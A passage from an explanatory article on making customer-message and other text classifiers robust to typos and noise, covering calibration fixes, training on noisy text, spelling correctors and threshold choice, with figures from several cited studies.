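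A company has to keep its training data to use this method. The distance may also miss the worst errors. If a typo makes the network classify a refund request as a message about account access, the message's vector may be close to the vectors of training messages on that topic, and the confidence will stay high.

*DisCal* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) corrects confidence in mathematical reasoning rather than classification. Misspelling 30% of the words in school maths problems cut DeepSeek-7B's accuracy from 85.7% to 59.1% and raised its ECE from 9.7 to 35.8 points. The method samples five answers to each problem and lowers the confidence when they disagree, using three weights fitted on noisy problems. On an easier set of problems, it cut the same model's ECE from 26.7 to 5.2 points and raised the AUROC for error detection from 0.64 to 0.82. With weights set by hand, the AUROC was just as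 high but the ECE was 13.2 points, so fitting on noisy problems improved only calibration. An ordinary classifier gives the same answer every time, so it would need something like MC dropout to produce disagreement.

### Training on noisy text

Unlike these corrections, training on noisy text can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Brom and Weigang fine-tuned Laya again after applying a random noise operation, such as adding typos or swapping words, to half of the training requests. They kept the original labels, so the noisy requests needed no new labelling.

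| Language | Change in accuracy, mixed noise | 95% interval | Change in accuracy, clean text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | +1.6 points | 0.7 to 2.4 | +0.3 points | −0.1 to 0.8 |
| English | +0.8 points | 0.1 to 1.5 | +0.3 points | −0.2 to 0.8 |

In Portuguese, noisy training raised accuracy under mixed noise from 93.0% to 94.6%. The model without noisy training scored 96.4% on clean text, so this simple change recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise, with no detectable harm on clean text. But 94.6% is just below the 95% target that Brom and Weigang set for accepted answers, so a threshold that accepted nearly every request would still miss the target.

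The training noise and the test noise came from the same set of operations, which makes the test easier than real use. Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, give some idea of what happens when the two differ. They trained BERT to recognise what people want when they make requests about flights, then retrained it separately for each type of noise. Programs generated the training noise. The test misspellings came from collections of human errors, and people wrote the test abbreviations, synonyms and paraphrases.

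| Change to the text | Clean text | Changed text | Changed text, after noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 98.8% | 73.1% | 98.1% |
| Misspellings | 98.8% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Abbreviations | 96.0% | 86.5% | 88.9% |
| Synonyms | 96.9% | 57.6% | 90.4% |
| Paraphrases | 97.1% | 90.9% | 90.5% |

Capitals are easy to imitate exactly, and training on them restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The training data covered only 40% of the abbreviations in the test, and training on them improved the result by about two requests out of 99, which could be luck. Training on machine-made paraphrases didn't help with human ones.

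The misspellings barely affected these predictions but did affect a second task, marking the words that give details such as a city or a time of day. Training on artificial misspellings raised the F1 score on misspellings made by people from 87.0 to 94.3, compared with 95.6 on clean text. This is good evidence that artificial typos can prepare a model for real ones. Adding misspellings to BERT's general pretraining instead, then fine-tuning on clean requests, had almost no effect.

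It is less certain whether training on one type of noise helps with another. *Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier image studies in which networks became robust to the noise they had trained on but not to other kinds. Training on keyboard typos may therefore not protect a text classifier against scanning errors or abbreviations such as "gr8". Mixing several types of noise in training, as Brom and Weigang did, is a sensible precaution.

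Noisy training ought to improve calibration too. Log loss is lowest on average when predicted probabilities match the true ones, so a model trained on texts with destroyed words should learn to be less confident about such texts. But Brom and Weigang measured only accuracy in their comparison, as did Krone and colleagues in theirs. Ferianc and colleagues studied more kinds of training noise, including dropout and softened labels, and concluded that accuracy and calibration are hard to optimise together. Tuning the noise for accuracy alone may therefore not give the best calibration.

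The closest test on text used paraphrases instead of typos. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained classifiers that judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. They generated several paraphrases of each answer and trained the classifiers to give them all similar scores. This lowered the ECE by up to 40%, although calibration wasn't a goal of the training.

They also found that training for consistency can reduce accuracy. Training the classifiers towards the plain average of the paraphrases' scores made their decisions steadier, but the classifiers drifted towards calling everything safe, and accuracy fell by about one point. A more cautious target avoided this. The researchers say that the gains extend to unfamiliar styles such as legalese and pirate talk, but their results are mixed. The share of answers with at least one rewording that reversed Llama Guard's decision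 rose from 6.5% to 10.0% among those it confidently rated safe, and fell from 58% to 37% among those it confidently rated unsafe.

### Correcting the text first

A corrector changes the message instead of the classifier, which suits companies that use a commercial model they can't retrain. But it can also change what the message means. Nguyen and Chen (2023), in *FiRo*, show an older method turning a "minor heart attack" into a "mother heart attack".

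They measure two properties of a corrector. For each clean text $x$ of $L$ words, they make noisy versions, correct them all, and put the results in a set $Z$ together with the original:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{|Z|+1-|\text{unique}(Z)|}{|Z|} \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\frac{\text{words of } z \text{ that match } x}{L}$$

Robustness is 1 if every version of a message comes out the same, and fidelity is 1 if every version comes out as the original. A program that replaced every message with "hello" would have almost perfect robustness but be useless. The method that produced "mother heart attack" maps each word to a fixed substitute regardless of the surrounding words. It had a robustness of 0.93 but a fidelity of only 0.68.

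Nguyen and Chen's corrector, FiRo, looks up the vocabulary words that are one edit away from the word in the message, then picks one using the word's letters and the words on either side. For "refnd", the candidates would include "refund" but not "delivery". There are usually well under 100 candidates instead of 100,000, so FiRo has fewer wrong words to choose from. Its robustness was 0.96 and its fidelity 0.91. On six classification tasks with deliberately harmful typos, BERT with FiRo usually did better than BERT with the other defences, except under the heaviest attacks by a program that could also query the corrector.

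FiRo, which was trained on artificial noise, did much worse on human typos. On typos from public software projects, it found 46% of the errors, and only 51% of its corrections were right. A wrong correction doesn't always harm the classifier, since the misspelt word may have been useless to it anyway, but these figures are a good reason to test a corrector on real messages before using it.

Hassan and colleagues built a more cautious corrector for medical abstracts. It changes a word only if the best candidate scores higher than the original by a set margin. The score depends on how common the candidate is and how well it fits the words on either side. The corrector does not change words of up to three letters or codes such as "IL-6", and it requires stronger evidence to change a word already in its vocabulary. They tested it with a simple classifier based on word counts.

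| Text | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7732 |
| With artificial scanning errors | 0.7654 |
| With errors, then corrected | 0.7717 |
| Clean, then corrected | 0.7721 |

The corrector recovered about 80% of the score lost to noise, but that loss was less than one point. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.0001 to 0.0122, so the true gain could be close to zero. The corrector made no harmful changes in a separate hand-made test, but it slightly lowered the score on clean abstracts, so it must have changed some of them. If these figures held for any mixture of clean and noisy texts, the corrector would raise the overall score when more than about 15% of the texts contained this much noise.

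Word-counting classifiers should benefit most from correction, since they treat "remdesivlr" and "remdesivir" as unrelated words. Hassan and colleagues tested BioBERT, a medical version of BERT, on 103 real abstracts and found that correction made no clear difference. The sample was small and the noise mild, so correction could still help BERT on messier text.

Yu and colleagues found that correcting French text generally improved accuracy, especially at the higher noise strength. Correcting the text and then applying the temperature fitted on the original text gave a better Brier score and log loss than either repair alone, for all six models at both strengths. This makes sense because correction brings the noisy text closer to the original.

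Correction can also make the classifier too confident. If the corrector picks the wrong word, the message still looks fluent, whereas the original typo might have lowered the classifier's confidence. The shop can reduce this risk by sending a message to an employee whenever the corrector had two candidates with similar scores.

It's hard to say whether noisy training or correction works better for classifiers, because these studies didn't compare the two under the same conditions. Náplava and colleagues made that comparison for translation and found that training on errors worked better. I expect the same for a company that can retrain its classifier, but it should test both.

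### Choosing thresholds on text like the real traffic

After any of these repairs, the shop still has to decide which answers to accept. One way is to work from costs. If a wrong automatic answer costs $C_e$ and an employee's check costs $C_r$, a calibrated classifier should answer alone when its confidence is above

$$\tau = 1-\frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If one mistake is as bad as ten checks, the threshold is 0.90. This works only if the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Brom and Weigang found that, with this threshold on clean Portuguese requests, the mistakes and checks from the overconfident multilingual Laya were together equivalent to 0.99 checks per request, about the same as having a person read everything. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.79. Noise that makes a classifier overconfident again would undo some of that reduction, so the temperature has to be fitted on text with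 the same noise.

The other way to choose a threshold is to set a target, such as 95% of accepted answers being right, and count right and wrong answers in a labelled sample. Recalibration does little for this method because the count depends almost entirely on how the messages rank. If the threshold fails because noisy text contains more mistakes, a new temperature won't fix it, and the labelled sample has to include those mistakes.

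In the invented example, a threshold of 0.75 meets the 95% target on the clean messages but reaches only 80% on the noisy ones. No other threshold meets the target on the noisy messages, so a shop that had used them to choose its threshold would have known it couldn't automate them yet.

The best sample is a random selection of recent messages, with their typos left in. Brom and Weigang's stricter rule needs at least 58 accepted messages for a 95% target and 298 for a 99% target. A shop with too few labels can add artificial typos to labelled clean messages at the rate it sees in its own traffic. This is better than using clean text, but it will miss any kind of noise the generator leaves out. Brom and Weigang say their own noise leaves out abbreviations, mixed languages and voice transcription errors.

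Thresholds need some margin even when they are chosen on a good sample. Brom and Weigang tested thresholds for the fine-tuned Laya on new requests from the same collection, with no added noise. Laya's accuracy was one point lower than on the original sample, and 41% of the thresholds chosen for a 99% target missed that target.

Using a random sample also protects only the average accuracy across all messages. If half of the shop's messages were like the clean ones in the example and half like the noisy ones, 88% of the accepted answers would be right overall, but accepted answers to customers who make typos would be wrong four times as often as those to other customers. The shop can check for this by measuring accuracy separately on messages with several misspelt words, and can set a higher threshold for those messages if it has enough labels.
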